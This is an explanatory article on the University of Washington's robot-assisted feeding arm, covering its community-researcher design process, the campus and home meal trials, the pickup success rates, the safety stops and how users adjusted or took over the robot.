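# Lessons from taking a feeding robot out of the lab: the work of Siddhartha Srinivasa and colleagues

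## Why the robot left the lab, and who designed it

In robot-assisted feeding, a robotic arm carries food from a plate to the mouth of a person who cannot feed themselves. The Personal Robotics Lab at the University of Washington, which the roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa founded, has worked on such an arm for about ten years. The arm, ADA (Assistive Dexterous Arm), grips a fork. The user picks a bite on a phone or laptop, and the arm spears it and brings it to the user's face. A camera on the wrist and a force sensor at the fork guide the motion. In 2024 the team tried the system in places where people normally eat. Six people ate one meal each on campus, and one of them, Jonathan Ko, a Seattle patent attorney with quadriplegia, then ate ten meals with it at home. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, March 2025)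 describes both trials and gives three lessons from them, about adjusting the robot, taking control of it and fitting it into daily life.

### Meals that depend on someone else

In 2010, about 1.8 million Americans needed help with eating because of a disability. Ko, who cannot move from the neck down because of an injury at the second neck vertebra, described relying on such help in the radio interview on which Sadiq's *People with motor impairments help develop robotic feeding assistant* (2025) is based. He has to schedule his meals and find a way to employ someone to feed him. When he first moved to Washington, he did not have full-time care and did not always know whether he would get a meal.

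Even when the caregiver does come, the meal can be uncomfortable. For *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (2019), Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues visited an assisted-living community and joined a communal meal with five people who needed help eating and five caregivers. They interviewed both groups, showed them a video of the robot, and sent a questionnaire to fifteen experts, including occupational therapists. Two of the five care recipients felt embarrassed to ask for help, and another felt like a child. Eight experts brought up the pace of feeding, and seven brought up the size of the bites. One caregiver worried about what a robot would take away: "when we feed, we talk, we laugh". The researchers turned these answers into a list of evaluation indicators, which later supplied the measures for the campus trial. They also assessed the lab's own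 robot against the indicators and found three gaps: too little testing with end users, weak detection and correction of anomalies, and a narrow range of foods.

The next study, *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), looked at eating in company. The researchers interviewed ten people who rely on caregivers to eat. They spoke by video and discussed nine one-minute films of a robot at a family meal, on a dinner date and at brunch with friends. The films showed each behavior going right and going wrong. In one, the robot mistakes a yawn for a request for food. Participants described feeling self-conscious, pressured and like a burden. A caregiver who is also eating and talking forgets the next bite, so the person has to interrupt the conversation to ask for it, and some would rather eat very little. People also hurry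 their chewing when a fork is waiting in front of their face. One woman ate less than she wanted when out with others and ate again when she got home. One man, though, enjoyed trading bites with his companion as part of the conversation.

Most participants preferred to call for a bite with a button and disliked the idea of the robot choosing the moment. They did not want the arm resting in front of their faces, and they wanted the robot to work alongside their caregivers, not replace them. From the interviews, the team derived eight design principles: customization, control, reliability, subtlety, minimalism, inclusivity, interactivity, and integration with the rest of the meal. The participants based these preferences on films, and the team recruited the eight men and two women mostly through one person's contacts. The paper calls for a long deployment with a physical robot.

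### Single steps and whole meals

According to Digital Trends, the project began with a visit Srinivasa made to a rehabilitation institute, where a young girl asked him for a robot that would let her eat by herself. The University of Washington describes the first breakthrough as a marshmallow on a fork, when the lab was still at Carnegie Mellon University, followed by fruit salad. Most of the research since then, in this lab and others, has studied the parts of a meal separately. Some groups study bite acquisition, which is getting a piece of food onto the fork, and others study bite transfer, which is bringing it to where the person can eat it. To measure one part, an experimenter has to keep the others constant, with fixed lighting, a few chosen foods and a set number of bites. In one earlier experiment by the lab, ten people each ate fifteen bites from three kinds of food, all in a lab.

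Such results are a poor guide to how a robot will perform over a whole meal. Suppose a bite takes five steps and each step works 98% of the time, independently of the rest. About 90% of bites will then go smoothly, but the chance of getting through 25 bites without a problem is only about 8%. Someone would have to step in several times during a meal, and in a lab that person is usually a researcher. Conditions outside the lab cause further problems. Ko pointed out that a heavy robot can tilt a table and that poor light can make face recognition fail. Nanavati and colleagues' comparison lists three other research robots that had each fed one person at home, but none had done so for an entire meal. The team therefore set a goal for the system as a whole: users should be able to feed themselves a meal of their choice outside the lab, with help only for setup, a first introduction and cutting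 up the food.

### The two community researchers

Amal Nanavati, then a doctoral student, led the work with Ethan Gordon. *Student Minigrant Story* (2025), published by CREATE, the university center that partly funded the home trial, names Srinivasa and Maya Cakmak as Nanavati's co-advisers and the paper's senior authors. Vy Nguyen, an occupational therapist at the company Hello Robot, helped plan and assess the meals at home. Two of the paper's eighteen authors, Ko and Tyler Schrenk, joined as community researchers, meaning people with the relevant disability who work as partners throughout the research.

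The method behind that title is community-based participatory research, which comes from the health sciences. Its premise is that people who live with a problem and academics who study it each know things the other does not, so the two groups have to share power, resources, knowledge and credit in a project meant to meet a community's need. This is far from the norm in the field. Nanavati and collaborators surveyed research on robots that physically assist disabled people and found that about half of the user studies included nobody with the relevant disability. In most of the others, researchers involved such people at the start to list their needs or at the end to try the finished robot, and engineers made the design decisions in between.

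A diving accident in 2012 had paralyzed Schrenk from the neck down. By the time of the 2023 study he was running a foundation that, according to the Allen School's *Setting the table for a brighter future* (2023), had provided more than $110,000 worth of assistive technology to people with mobility impairments. For a long time he would let only his mother feed him. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me". He met the team in 2018, took part in pilot studies, and became a community researcher in 2021 (February 2022, according to the social-dining paper). For that paper he helped design the films, recruited participants, led the interviews and joined half of the ten meetings in which the team coded what people had said. Participants talked with him about experiences the academics had never had, and he sometimes gave them advice on their own equipment. When illness or insurance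 trouble delayed him, the academics stopped work too.

The community researchers met the team semi-weekly to work on the robot itself. The academics explained technical ideas, such as the difference between planning a motion and carrying it out, so that the two men could weigh the options themselves. In some sessions, a community researcher described how he would like to direct the arm while someone drew and revised the screen in a picture editor. In a pilot session, Schrenk compared three mock-ups for choosing a bite on his own phone. The largest decision to come from him was the web app. Prospective users had told the team that they already had enough devices around their heads. Schrenk knew from his nonprofit work that many such people had a way of operating a phone or laptop, so an app that runs in any browser would need no new equipment.

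The team planned its first multi-day deployment for Schrenk's home, but he died in 2023, months before it could happen. His friend Ko took up the role to honor his work. Ko cannot sit up on consecutive days and spends some days in bed, where he can't use a robot that mounts only on a wheelchair. So the team built a mount for a wheeled hospital table.

### What can go wrong at a meal

The team also worked with Schrenk to list off-nominals, the engineering term for events in which the user, the robot or the surroundings depart from the plan.

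| The user | The robot | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| no longer wants the bite | collides with an object | food falls off the fork |
| turns to a conversation | fails to perceive the bite | user, robot and plate are in an unexpected arrangement |
| cannot eat, for instance while coughing | fails to acquire the bite | the local network fails |
| eats only part of the bite | fails to perceive the face | the device running the web app fails |
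| clicks the wrong button | stops too far from the face | voice control fails, for instance because of noise |

A better algorithm for spearing food would remove one of these fifteen entries, perhaps two, and engineering can't prevent others, such as a person coughing. Schrenk observed that users could resolve many of the events themselves if the system gave them control (for instance, to repeat a motion or steer the arm directly) and customizability (the ability to change the robot's settings to suit the place). The whole design rests on that idea, which the team calls its key insight in the paper.

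Schrenk and the team then settled on five principles:

- **Portability:** the system must not hinder anyone's mobility, and it must be easy to transport and set up.
- **Safety:** it must not harm the user, other people or objects nearby.
- **Reliability:** it must dependably acquire and transfer the foods the user regularly eats.
- **Customizability:** the user should be able to fit it to their circumstances and preferences.
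- **User control:** the user should have fallback control, and see enough of what the system is doing to make use of it.

Three of these carry over from the social-dining study. The list omits some features that study's participants had hoped for, such as passing food to friends or wiping the user's face.

### Few people or many

A team with limited time has to choose between working with a few users at length and seeing many briefly. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) compares the feeding project with two others, a mobile robot that its user steers remotely and an arm that shares control with its user. Long work with one or two people uncovers details that a short session misses, such as a person's voice being weaker on some days, which makes speech recognition worse. It also continues after the novelty of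 the robot has worn off. But it cannot show how much needs differ across a community. That requires seeing many people, as the shared-control group did when it rented a booth at a rehabilitation trade fair and ran sessions with 24 participants in four days.

The study's location also affects who does the work of travel and setup. A participant who comes to a lab may have to book a caregiver and a vehicle and reschedule meals and medicines around the appointment, and payment for the hours of the study does not cover that effort. A home visit shifts most of the work to the researchers, who need a robot that survives the journey and that they can repair on site. The paper treats a campus venue outside the lab as an intermediate step between the lab and the home.

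Researchers get publications, funding and careers from their studies, while a participant may get an hourly fee. The feeding team looked for other ways to be useful. It wrote a script to automate a mailing list for a community researcher and found him help with an appeal against a health insurer.

Nanavati's thesis, *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots* (2025), repeats the three lessons of the March paper and adds a fourth, to work with end users and stakeholders. This lesson rests on design decisions whose origin is known, chiefly the web app and the table mount. It is a judgment from experience, since nobody built a second robot without community researchers for comparison. The table mount still makes a good case for it, because Ko ate four of his ten meals at home in bed.

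### The design of the two trials

The campus trial tested how the system performs with different users, and the home trial tested it in the varied circumstances of one user's home. On campus, five participants and Ko each ate one meal. The C-numbers below give the injured neck vertebra, counted from the top. Arthrogryposis is a condition in which joints are stiff from birth.

| Person | Age | Condition | Operated the app by | Place | Main foods |
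|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 49 | C3 spinal cord injury | voice | conference room | pizza, broccoli |
| P2 | 42 | C5 spinal cord injury | stylus | office | chicken, salad |
| P3 | 45 | arthrogryposis | stylus | conference room | sandwich, brownies |
| P4 | 62 | C3 spinal cord injury | touch | office | chicken, potatoes |
| P5 | 61 | C5–6 spinal cord injury | touch | office | salmon, Brussels sprouts |
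| Ko | 43 | C2 spinal cord injury | mouth joystick | cafeteria | stir-fried beef, tofu |

All six participants need a caregiver's help to eat, though P3 and P5 sometimes feed themselves with tools made for them. Each person had a half-hour video call before a 90-minute session, and was paid $25 an hour plus travel costs. The researchers cut up the food, stood the robot on a tripod beside the wheelchair, put an emergency stop button within reach and guided the person through one practice bite. During the meal, one researcher ate with the participant, another took notes, and a third watched the software, ready to shut it down. The rules for both trials allowed a researcher intervention, meaning a physical or software fix by the team, if the participant asked for it, if the robot behaved unexpectedly or dangerously, or if the participant seemed distressed.

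A researcher used video to log every button press, robot motion, off-nominal event and intervention, and whether each attempt at acquisition and transfer succeeded. Participants rated their usual way of eating before the meal and the robot after it, on measures such as independence, safety and getting the next bite when they wanted it. They also answered two standard questionnaires, the NASA Task Load Index for mental and physical workload and the System Usability Scale. They gave all these ratings aloud to the people who had built the robot, which can encourage politeness, so the researchers reminded them that criticism was useful. The team ran no tests of statistical significance because there were only six participants. The six did not all use quite the same machine, because the team repaired faults and raised the arm's speed after P1's meal and made further repairs before P4's.

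The campus trial left out much of what the team considered most important. Participants could not teleoperate the arm, meaning control it directly with buttons in the app. They could customize only two settings: how close to the mouth the fork stopped, and whether the arm moved in by itself once it had detected a face. The community researchers had advised that newcomers focus on a device's basic functions. The team also switched off the software that learns from failed bites, to make the system more reliable. The trial could therefore show how people coped with the basic system, but evidence for the value of full customizability and control had to come from Ko's home.

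That trial ran from Monday to Friday in September 2024. Ko used the robot for breakfast and dinner on the three days he spent in his wheelchair, and for a snack and dinner on the two days he spent in bed. He, the team and the occupational therapist had set five goals: to eat dinner while watching television, to eat dinner with a caregiver, to feed himself while a caregiver did other work, to eat breakfast while working, and to eat a midday snack while working. The menus included pizza, chicken teriyaki, avocado toast and charcuterie, but not ramen, which he loves. Ko and the researchers chose the foods based on his tastes and on what the robot could pick up, so the menus were easier for the robot than his usual diet.

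Before each meal the researchers set up the robot, tried a few test bites and cut the food. Ko then adjusted the settings himself and began eating. One researcher monitored the software while one or two others took notes, and afterwards they interviewed Ko, his caregivers or both. Three caregivers took part over the week, and one was scheduled to be there throughout every meal except the Tuesday snack. The occupational therapist rated Ko's independence on a Medicare scale, and a single researcher sorted the interview quotations into themes.

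## How the robot delivers a bite, and where it fails

The robot in both trials uses a Kinova JACO, a commercial arm with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. The camera on its wrist measures depth as well as color, and the sensor in the fork measures force and torque. Both send data by Wi-Fi to a laptop that does the computing. Some earlier wheelchair-mounted robots had wires running from the gripper, which restricted the arm and could trip people. This one can run on the wheelchair's battery or a portable power station, so no cable leaves the mount. Nanavati and colleagues put its cost at about $50,000, compared with about $8,600 for Obi, a commercial table-mounted feeder that repeats preset motions.

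### From a tap on the screen to the mouth

A bite starts with the arm in its "above plate" configuration, where the camera streams video of the food to the web app. The user taps a point on the piece they want. Segment Anything, an image model that can outline objects without identifying them, produces three possible outlines, each with a dot showing roughly where the fork will land. The user picks one or taps again.

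The other two mock-ups that Schrenk compared used buttons, one with a button for each piece of food and one with a button for each kind. Buttons suit people whose devices cannot easily point at an arbitrary spot. But a button for every piece clutters the screen, and a user can do little if the software keeps mislabeling a food. Tapping a point works for any bite-sized food, and on campus it worked even for pink salmon on a red plate.

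While the user chooses, the software finds the plate in the image and estimates the table's height from the area around the plate. The arm then moves above the food and makes three short motions: it approaches, moves the fork inside the food, and lifts. If the force on the fork passes a limit, the arm stops that motion and starts the next. It carries the bite to the "resting" configuration, where the user either continues or, if the fork is empty, sends the arm back to the plate. Once the arm is at "staging", a face detector locates the mouth and the fork moves there in a straight line, which makes its path easy to predict. After eating, the user presses a button to send the arm away.

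Auto-continue can replace three of these button presses. For two of them, the software has to detect whether there is food on the fork. Because food varies so much in shape and color, the software compares each new image with stored depth measurements of the empty fork, whose shape is constant. After a pickup, the arm moves to the face if the estimated probability of food stays at 75% or more for three seconds, and back to the plate if it stays at 25% or less. Otherwise it waits for the user. A bent fork or a shifted camera can disrupt the method, and the campus trial did not include it.

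### Seven ways to pick up food

The three-part pickup comes from a study of how people use forks. For *Towards General Single-Utensil Food Acquisition with Human-Informed Actions* (2023), Gordon, Nanavati and colleagues recorded nine people without disabilities as they picked up 496 bites of 13 foods and fed them to a mechanical mouth. They described each motion with 26 numbers, such as the fork's angle and its speed inside the food, and grouped similar motions to get 11 representative ones. A robot then tried these 11 and three older skewering motions on 14 foods, ten times each. With the best of the 11 for each food, it succeeded 94.6% of the time. The older motions never picked up jello or spinach. Jello slid off unless the fork rotated as it rose, and the fork had to push spinach sideways against the plate.

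The feeding robot uses little of that repertoire. Six of its seven pickup motions are the three older skewering motions (with the handle vertical, the tines vertical, or the whole fork tilted) and three variants that tilt the fork back while lifting. Only the seventh comes from the human recordings.

The robot can also learn which of its motions suits an unfamiliar food. From an image of the bite, the software estimates each motion's chance of success and adds a bonus for motions it has little data on, so the robot sometimes tries those too. Some of these trials fail, and the user misses a bite. In the 2023 experiment, where the robot could use all 11 motions derived from human eating, about half the attempts succeeded in the first round of 14 foods, and the rate did not reach 80% until the eighth round.

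Learning was switched off for the campus trial, so the robot used one fixed motion throughout each meal, except that P3 asked for a different one for his strawberries. The trial therefore did not test how well the robot chooses among its motions. The 94.6% from the lab is also not a fair forecast for the trial, because a researcher there had marked the center of each piece of food by hand and the figure includes only the best motion for each food.

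### What the fork missed

On campus, the robot got food onto the fork in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%. The table lists the meals in chronological order, with the foods the robot tried to pick up at least three times.

| Person | Software | Successful attempts | Main foods | Median time per bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | original | 15/19 (79%) | pizza 14/18 | 2:26 |
| P2 | first patch | 24/37 (65%) | chicken 11/13, broccoli 9/12, pasta 4/12 | 1:10 |
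| P3 | first patch | 31/45 (69%) | sandwich 16/17, brownie 7/7, strawberry 4/17 | 1:00 |
| Ko | first patch | 14/18 (78%) | strawberry 3/4, tofu 3/3, grape 3/3 | 1:41 |
| P4 | both patches | 30/34 (88%) | chicken 13/13, potato 12/12, cauliflower 5/9 | 1:10 |
| P5 | both patches | 23/29 (79%) | macaroni and cheese 7/10, Brussels sprouts 6/7, salmon 5/7 | 1:15 |

P3's strawberries and P2's pasta account for 21 of the 45 misses. Without those two foods, the success rate would be 84%. The strawberries were very soft, and several slid off as the fork rose or fell off on the way to "resting". Others curved the same way as the tines, so the fork pushed them aside. Cauliflower and a piece of bagel moved away for the same reason. P2's pasta spirals rolled away from the fork five times, and twice the software outlined only part of a spiral, so the fork came down at the wrong angle. The fork went between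 the pieces of macaroni.

Some misses came from errors in locating the food or the fork. The software misjudged the depth of pizza pieces that the fork partly hid from the camera, so the fork stopped too high. At least two bolts had loosened in one finger of the gripper, which made the gripper hold the fork off-center. Researchers had to nudge the fork back into line during three of the meals.

A similar problem came up in Ko's home, where damage to the camera's housing in transit had changed its angle. An angular error shifts the fork sideways in proportion to the distance between camera and plate, which varied by about 10 cm from meal to meal. With an error of 0.05 radians (about three degrees), a 10 cm change in distance moves the fork 100 mm × 0.05 = 5 mm, enough to make a small piece of food roll away. Correcting the aim for one meal would therefore not have fixed it for the next.

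In the first patch, after P1's meal, the team fixed the depth error, let users zoom in on the plate, and raised the joints' speed limit by 66% for most motions. In the second, before P4's meal, the team tightened the bolts and programmed the arm to plan its whole descent into the food before moving. The success rate was 69% for the three people who used the robot between the patches and 84% for the two who used it after the second. But P4 and P5 had no strawberries or pasta spirals, so the difference in food may explain the improvement just as well as the patches do.

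Bite transfer was far more reliable. The fork stopped where the person could eat from it every time for five of the six people, and 94% of the time for P1.

### How many misses people will accept

Nanavati and colleagues compare the pickup results with a threshold of 80%, which they treat as good enough for practical use. The figure comes from *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), which reports the lab's earlier experiment with ten people with motor impairments. The researchers included deliberate errors in some trials and asked participants what share of errors they would tolerate during a meal. The average answers were about 30% for picking up food and 25% for bringing it to the mouth. A 30% tolerance for pickup errors implies a threshold of 70%, not 80%.

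In a footnote, the 2025 paper attributes the difference to the kind of average, giving 70% as the arithmetic mean and 80% as the geometric mean of the same raw data. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. For positive numbers, it is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so success rates that average 70% cannot have a geometric mean of 80%.

The figure could still be right if the team averaged the failure rates, which the question asked for. Suppose one person tolerates 8% misses and another 50%. The arithmetic mean is 29%, but the geometric mean is √(8 × 50) = 20%, or 80% success. Converted to success rates, the same answers are 92% and 50%, with a geometric mean of about 68%. The threshold isn't firm, because in this example it moves by 12 points depending on whether the team averages successes or failures.

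Gordon (2023), in *Tractably Adaptable Food Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, gives a different explanation: 70% is the average for the people who came to the lab, and 80% is the target after "averaging with online participants", eight people who had only watched videos of the robot. If the 80% is a simple average over all 18 people, the online group must have wanted a success rate of about 92% on average. The individual answers would show which account is correct.

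The 2020 paper supports only the lower figure. Ten people who had tried the robot would, on average, accept about three misses in ten. The campus average of 75% meets that standard, as do four of the six meals. At 80%, the average falls short and only P4's meal passes.

### Stopping the arm

Several safeguards keep the arm from hurting anyone. It stops if the force on the fork exceeds a limit, which is 1 newton (about the weight of a small apple) on the approach to the face, 4 newtons in most other motions, and around 50 newtons while picking up food. A separate program, the watchdog, checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm also stops if it gets no all-clear from the watchdog for half a second. The planning software places virtual walls around the workspace, including one about 30 cm in front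 of the face when the arm moves to "resting" or "staging".

These protections also interrupt meals. When the force sensor lost its Wi-Fi connection, as it did several times for P2 and P4, the arm could not move. Sometimes the connection came back by itself, and at other times researchers restarted the sensor or lifted the router off the floor.

The protections did not prevent two large, unexpected swings of the arm. The software samples random arm postures and links them into a path, and it has between half a second and two seconds to find and shorten that path. The result can avoid every known obstacle and still take a long route. During P3's meal, the arm made an extremely large motion on its way to the food. A researcher pressed the emergency stop, but the press did not register, and a second researcher had to shut down the control software. During Ko's meal, the arm made a similar motion,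 and Ko pressed the button himself, which stopped the arm at once.

The team later replaced the button's worn adapter. The button failure in P3's meal is more serious than the swing, because the watchdog can't stop the motion when someone presses the button if the press never reaches it. The backup was a researcher watching the software, and a person eating at home without the team would not have that backup.

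To prevent more swings, the second patch made the software reject any path in which the six joints together turn more than 10 radians, or about one and a half full turns. Sometimes, though, the only path the software can find in time exceeds the limit. That happened once in P4's meal, and a researcher raised the limit and restarted the program. It also happened at home, where Ko could get around it by steering the arm.

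### Where the time goes

The median bite took between one minute and almost two and a half, not counting conversation between bites, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. For P4, most of that time was spent picking up the food and moving it to his mouth, the two stages where the arm most often has to stop to process images and plan. Nanavati and colleagues think better planning software could make the robot considerably faster.

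P1's bites took the longest. He had the slower version of the arm, but the paper attributes the difference mainly to voice control. Voice control is designed for pressing buttons, so to tap a piece of food he had to zoom in through a series of numbered grids. This took a median of 22 seconds, compared with about six for people who used touch or a stylus. He could not give a command while chewing, which took him about 30 seconds per bite, or while anyone was talking, so the fork stayed in front of his face until he had swallowed and the conversation had paused. Ko could use his mouth joystick while others talked, but not while he was chewing. People who used their hands could send the arm away as soon as the food was in their mouths.

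A caregiver is much faster than the robot. When the team timed a video of Schrenk eating berries and a protein bar, they found that the caregiver picked up each bite and brought it to his mouth in one to three seconds, then had the next one ready by the time he finished chewing, about 15 seconds later. The robot does not prepare the next bite while the user chews, so a faster arm would close only part of the gap. However, steering an arm entirely by hand can be far slower than either. One participant in the 2020 study, an experienced user of assistive technology who had access to a Kinova arm without autonomous features, estimated that picking up a single piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take 45 minutes.

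Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell have worked on another part of the delay, the signal for the robot to bring the food. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat to pick up head movements, chewing and speech. A model trained on 14 people without impairments uses one second of this data to predict the time until the next bite. The arm moves forward while the prediction is below a threshold that the user can set, and stops when it is above. The predictions are rough, with an average error of 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. But the system keeps updating them, so the arm can pause if the person starts talking.

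Fifteen people without impairments compared the wearable system with two others, in which the arm came when they opened their mouths or every 45 seconds. When they ate alone, 13 rated the wearable system's timing as just right, nine said the same of the open-mouth system, and none did of the fixed interval. When they ate in conversation, eight rated the wearable system's timing as just right, and eight said the same of the fixed interval. Two people with motor impairments then tried the wearable system at home for 12 bites each. Both liked it, but they chose opposite ends of the range for how assertive the robot should be.

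The experiment did not include a button, which is the method the Washington robot uses. It also covered only the fork's approach, so it would not have solved P1's problem of sending the arm away after a bite. The auto-continue setting that detects an empty fork might have helped him more.

### From fork to spoon

A fork cannot serve soup or yogurt. *Study in Spoons*, a March 2026 workshop paper by Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues, describes the lab's attempt to adapt the arm to a spoon. The researchers added the Articutool, a two-jointed motorized wrist that keeps the spoon level while the arm moves, and tried it with pecans, yogurt and tomato soup.

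The robot had trouble selecting a bite from a bowl because its image model outlined the whole contents as one piece, so the spoon went to the center every time. With pecans, the spoon dug a pit and then came up nearly empty. Yogurt stuck to the underside of the spoon and dripped later. Soup sometimes sprayed, and the spoon could not reach the bottom of the bowl because the wrist's motors hit the rim.

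Keeping the spoon level also makes it harder to find a path to the mouth. Earlier, requiring the fork to stay face-up had made planning take about four times as long, and the team left the requirement out because speared food rarely fell off. With the spoon, planning often failed, and the arm sometimes rose above the person's head or reached around the side of the wheelchair.

The researchers showed videos of these trials to a community researcher with quadriplegia in a one-hour interview over Zoom. He expected to feel safer with a spoon than with a fork coming at his face, but when he saw the overhead motions he said he "would have kill-switched immediately". He rejected wiping the spoon on the rim of the bowl because it would slow each bite. He preferred a guard under the spoon to catch drips, or a bowl closer to his face, and suggested a plate with a raised edge that the robot could push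 loose food against. The team plans to try these ideas, along with a longer, bent spoon that would keep the motors clear of the bowl.

The people eating in the videos were researchers, and the paper gives no success rates, so it can't show how well a person with quadriplegia could eat a bowl of soup with the robot. It does identify problems to solve before a trial like the one on campus.

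## How users adjust the robot and take it over

Several years before the two trials, the lab tested how much a feeding robot should decide by itself. In this 2020 experiment, whose participants also estimated how many errors they would tolerate, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the decisions between the user and the software. In the "low autonomy" mode, the user made three choices for each bite: whether the fork should go into the food vertically or tilted, when the arm should approach, and at what angle it should present the food. In each of three "partial autonomy" modes, the software made one of these choices. The robot carried out all the motions itself in every mode, even low autonomy.

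Each of the ten participants tried low autonomy once and each partial mode twice, once normally and once with a deliberate error from which the robot recovered after one try. They then rated how much control they had over the meal, how much effort it took, and how willing they would be to use such a robot every day. The eight people who only watched videos answered similar questions online.

Neither the lab experiment nor the online version found a statistically significant difference between the levels of autonomy. Participants said that low autonomy took more effort than a fully autonomous version they had tried earlier, but letting the software make one of the three choices did not seem to help. Nobody noticed the timing error, a five-second delay. The paper concludes that more autonomy is not always better, but the null result is weak evidence for this, since an experiment with ten people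 can easily miss a real preference. The design also favored user control, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that any pickup the user chose would succeed, and had made some of the software's choices fail on purpose.

The participants' comments are more informative than the ratings. One person wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed. Another liked autonomy as long as it worked, but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after a failure. The choice of interface did produce significant differences. People rated voice control higher when eating alone and a web page higher on most questions when eating with others. This fits P1's experience on campus, where conversation interfered with his voice commands.

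Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, asked how much control a user would want when adjusting the robot to a new seating position. If someone sits at an angle to the table, the camera may not see the whole plate. In a one-hour Zoom interview, the researchers showed simulated videos of three solutions to a man with quadriplegia who had used the robot before. The user could steer the arm until the plate was centered, steer it roughly into place and let the software finish, or leave the whole search to the software. He said he would use the shared option "99% of the time", but would rather find the plate himself if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over. The researchers acknowledge that this was one person's opinion about one task, and that he had not tried any of the three methods on the robot.

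### An app that runs the meal

In the 2025 system, the web app runs the sequence of steps, which the robot's own program did in earlier research systems. The robot's actions are separate, such as moving above the plate or picking up a selected piece of food. The app starts one action, receives the result and lets the user choose what to do next, so the user can repeat a step, skip it or go back. During P1's meal, for example, the robot reported an error although it had picked up the food. He sent the arm back above the plate, pressed "skip acquisition" and carried on with the bite already on the fork.

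This arrangement also makes the user's phone part of the control system. When a full-screen pop-up covered the app during P4's meal, the app sometimes canceled the robot's motion.

The user can pause the arm while it is moving, then choose in the app to resume, retry or go back. If none of these helps, the user can switch to teleoperation, which has three sets of buttons. The first moves the fork in a straight line along any of three axes, the second rotates it, and the third turns each of the arm's six joints separately. Nanavati and colleagues use the term variable autonomy for this ability to move between levels of control during a bite.

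In the settings menu, the user can change how far from the mouth the fork stops, the arm's speed near the face, the three arm configurations and the three auto-continue options. The user can also choose between two "planning scenes" (the software's models of the surroundings), one for a user in a wheelchair and one for a user in bed with the robot on a hospital table. To change an arm configuration, the user steers the arm to a new posture and saves it. The screen for the "staging" posture shows whether the software can find the user's face from there, and has buttons for trying the motions to and from the new posture, so the user can check a change before relying on it in a meal.

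Much of this came from the sessions with the community researchers. The team developed the pause, back, resume and retry buttons in the picture editor. Auto-continue came from a discussion of every step in a bite, which showed that some users would want fewer button presses. The team also decided that the app should display the elapsed time while the software plans a motion, the percentage completed while the arm moves, and a lock icon when the arm will stay still until the user presses something. After Schrenk compared the three mock-ups for choosing a bite, he and the academics agreed to start with tapping on the image, which gave users the most control. They planned to add buttons for each kind of food later, for people who would rather not choose every piece.

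### Who solved the problems on campus

On campus, users resolved 47 off-nominals through the app, and researchers intervened 24 times.

| Person | Resolved by the user | Researcher interventions | Share resolved by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| P2 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| P3 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Ko | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| P4 | 22 | 3 | 88% |
| P5 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Total | 47 | 24 | 66% |

According to the paper's text, users could resolve 16% of the off-nominals in P1's meal and 88% in P2's, but the counts in its table, used here, imply the reverse. Those counts exclude the 45 missed bites.

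According to the log of P4's meal, 13 of his 22 events were browser pop-ups or tabs that opened over the app, such as a request to sign in to Google. In two more, the app's live-video view opened by itself, perhaps because his phone's voice control had misheard the conversation. He closed each one and continued eating. These events did interrupt his meal, but they have little to do with how well people can manage a robot. Without the 13 browser events, the overall share of events that users resolved falls from 66% to 59%.

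The logs also record the other problems. In 14 cases, a motion failed or froze, or the robot wrongly reported an error, and the user usually pressed "retry" or went back and chose the food again. In eight cases, none of the outlines on the screen matched the piece the person wanted, so they tapped another point. Twice, someone sent an empty fork toward their face and then called it back. The participants handled all of this with simple buttons, which they had learned to use in one practice bite.

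The interventions were mostly of another kind. Researchers straightened the fork in the gripper eight times, restored the force sensor's connection five times and moved the plate three times. An adjustable "above plate" configuration might have made some of the plate moves unnecessary, but the fork could not be straightened through the app. Users also needed the researchers after an emergency stop. When P5 pressed the button by mistake, a researcher had to restart the software before she could continue eating. P2's low share therefore reflects the faults in her meal, chiefly the loose fork and the failing sensor, more than her skill with the app.

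### What Ko did at home

The arm had little room to move in Ko's home. His mouth joystick was close to his face, and his laptop or phone was in front of him, often on a hospital table at face height. The lighting, the position of the plate and the tilt of his bed or wheelchair changed from meal to meal. He sometimes described the arm's task as "threading a needle".

He started every meal by checking the saved arm configurations against the setup in front of him. He moved "above plate" to wherever the plate was. He adjusted "resting" and tested the motions to and from it until the arm stayed well clear of his computer, and he adjusted "staging" until the software found his face reliably. For some problems, he asked for help instead of adjusting the robot. He had a caregiver or a researcher move the laptop or joystick, and when he realized that reflections on his forehead were causing false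 face detections, he had a caregiver put a cap on him.

In some light, nothing made face detection accurate enough. Because he did not want the robot to approach his eyes on its own, he then steered the fork from the "resting" posture to his mouth himself. This could take many separate movements and was mentally tiring, so he found a "resting" posture from which he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button.

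He also found several ways to share the work of picking up food with the robot. When the software could not find an acceptable path to the plate, he moved the arm a little and let it try again from there. When the damaged camera housing threw off the robot's aim, he could let the arm move above the food, pause it and steer the fork the rest of the way. Sometimes he did the whole pickup by hand. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had kept repeating a failed attempt and left him no way to take over.

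Ko needed these methods often. The robot acquired at least 80% of bites autonomously in only five of the ten meals, and transferred at least 80% autonomously in six. In the other meals, he combined autonomy with teleoperation. The paper does not report how many bites he teleoperated or how often researchers intervened at home, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining work he did himself.

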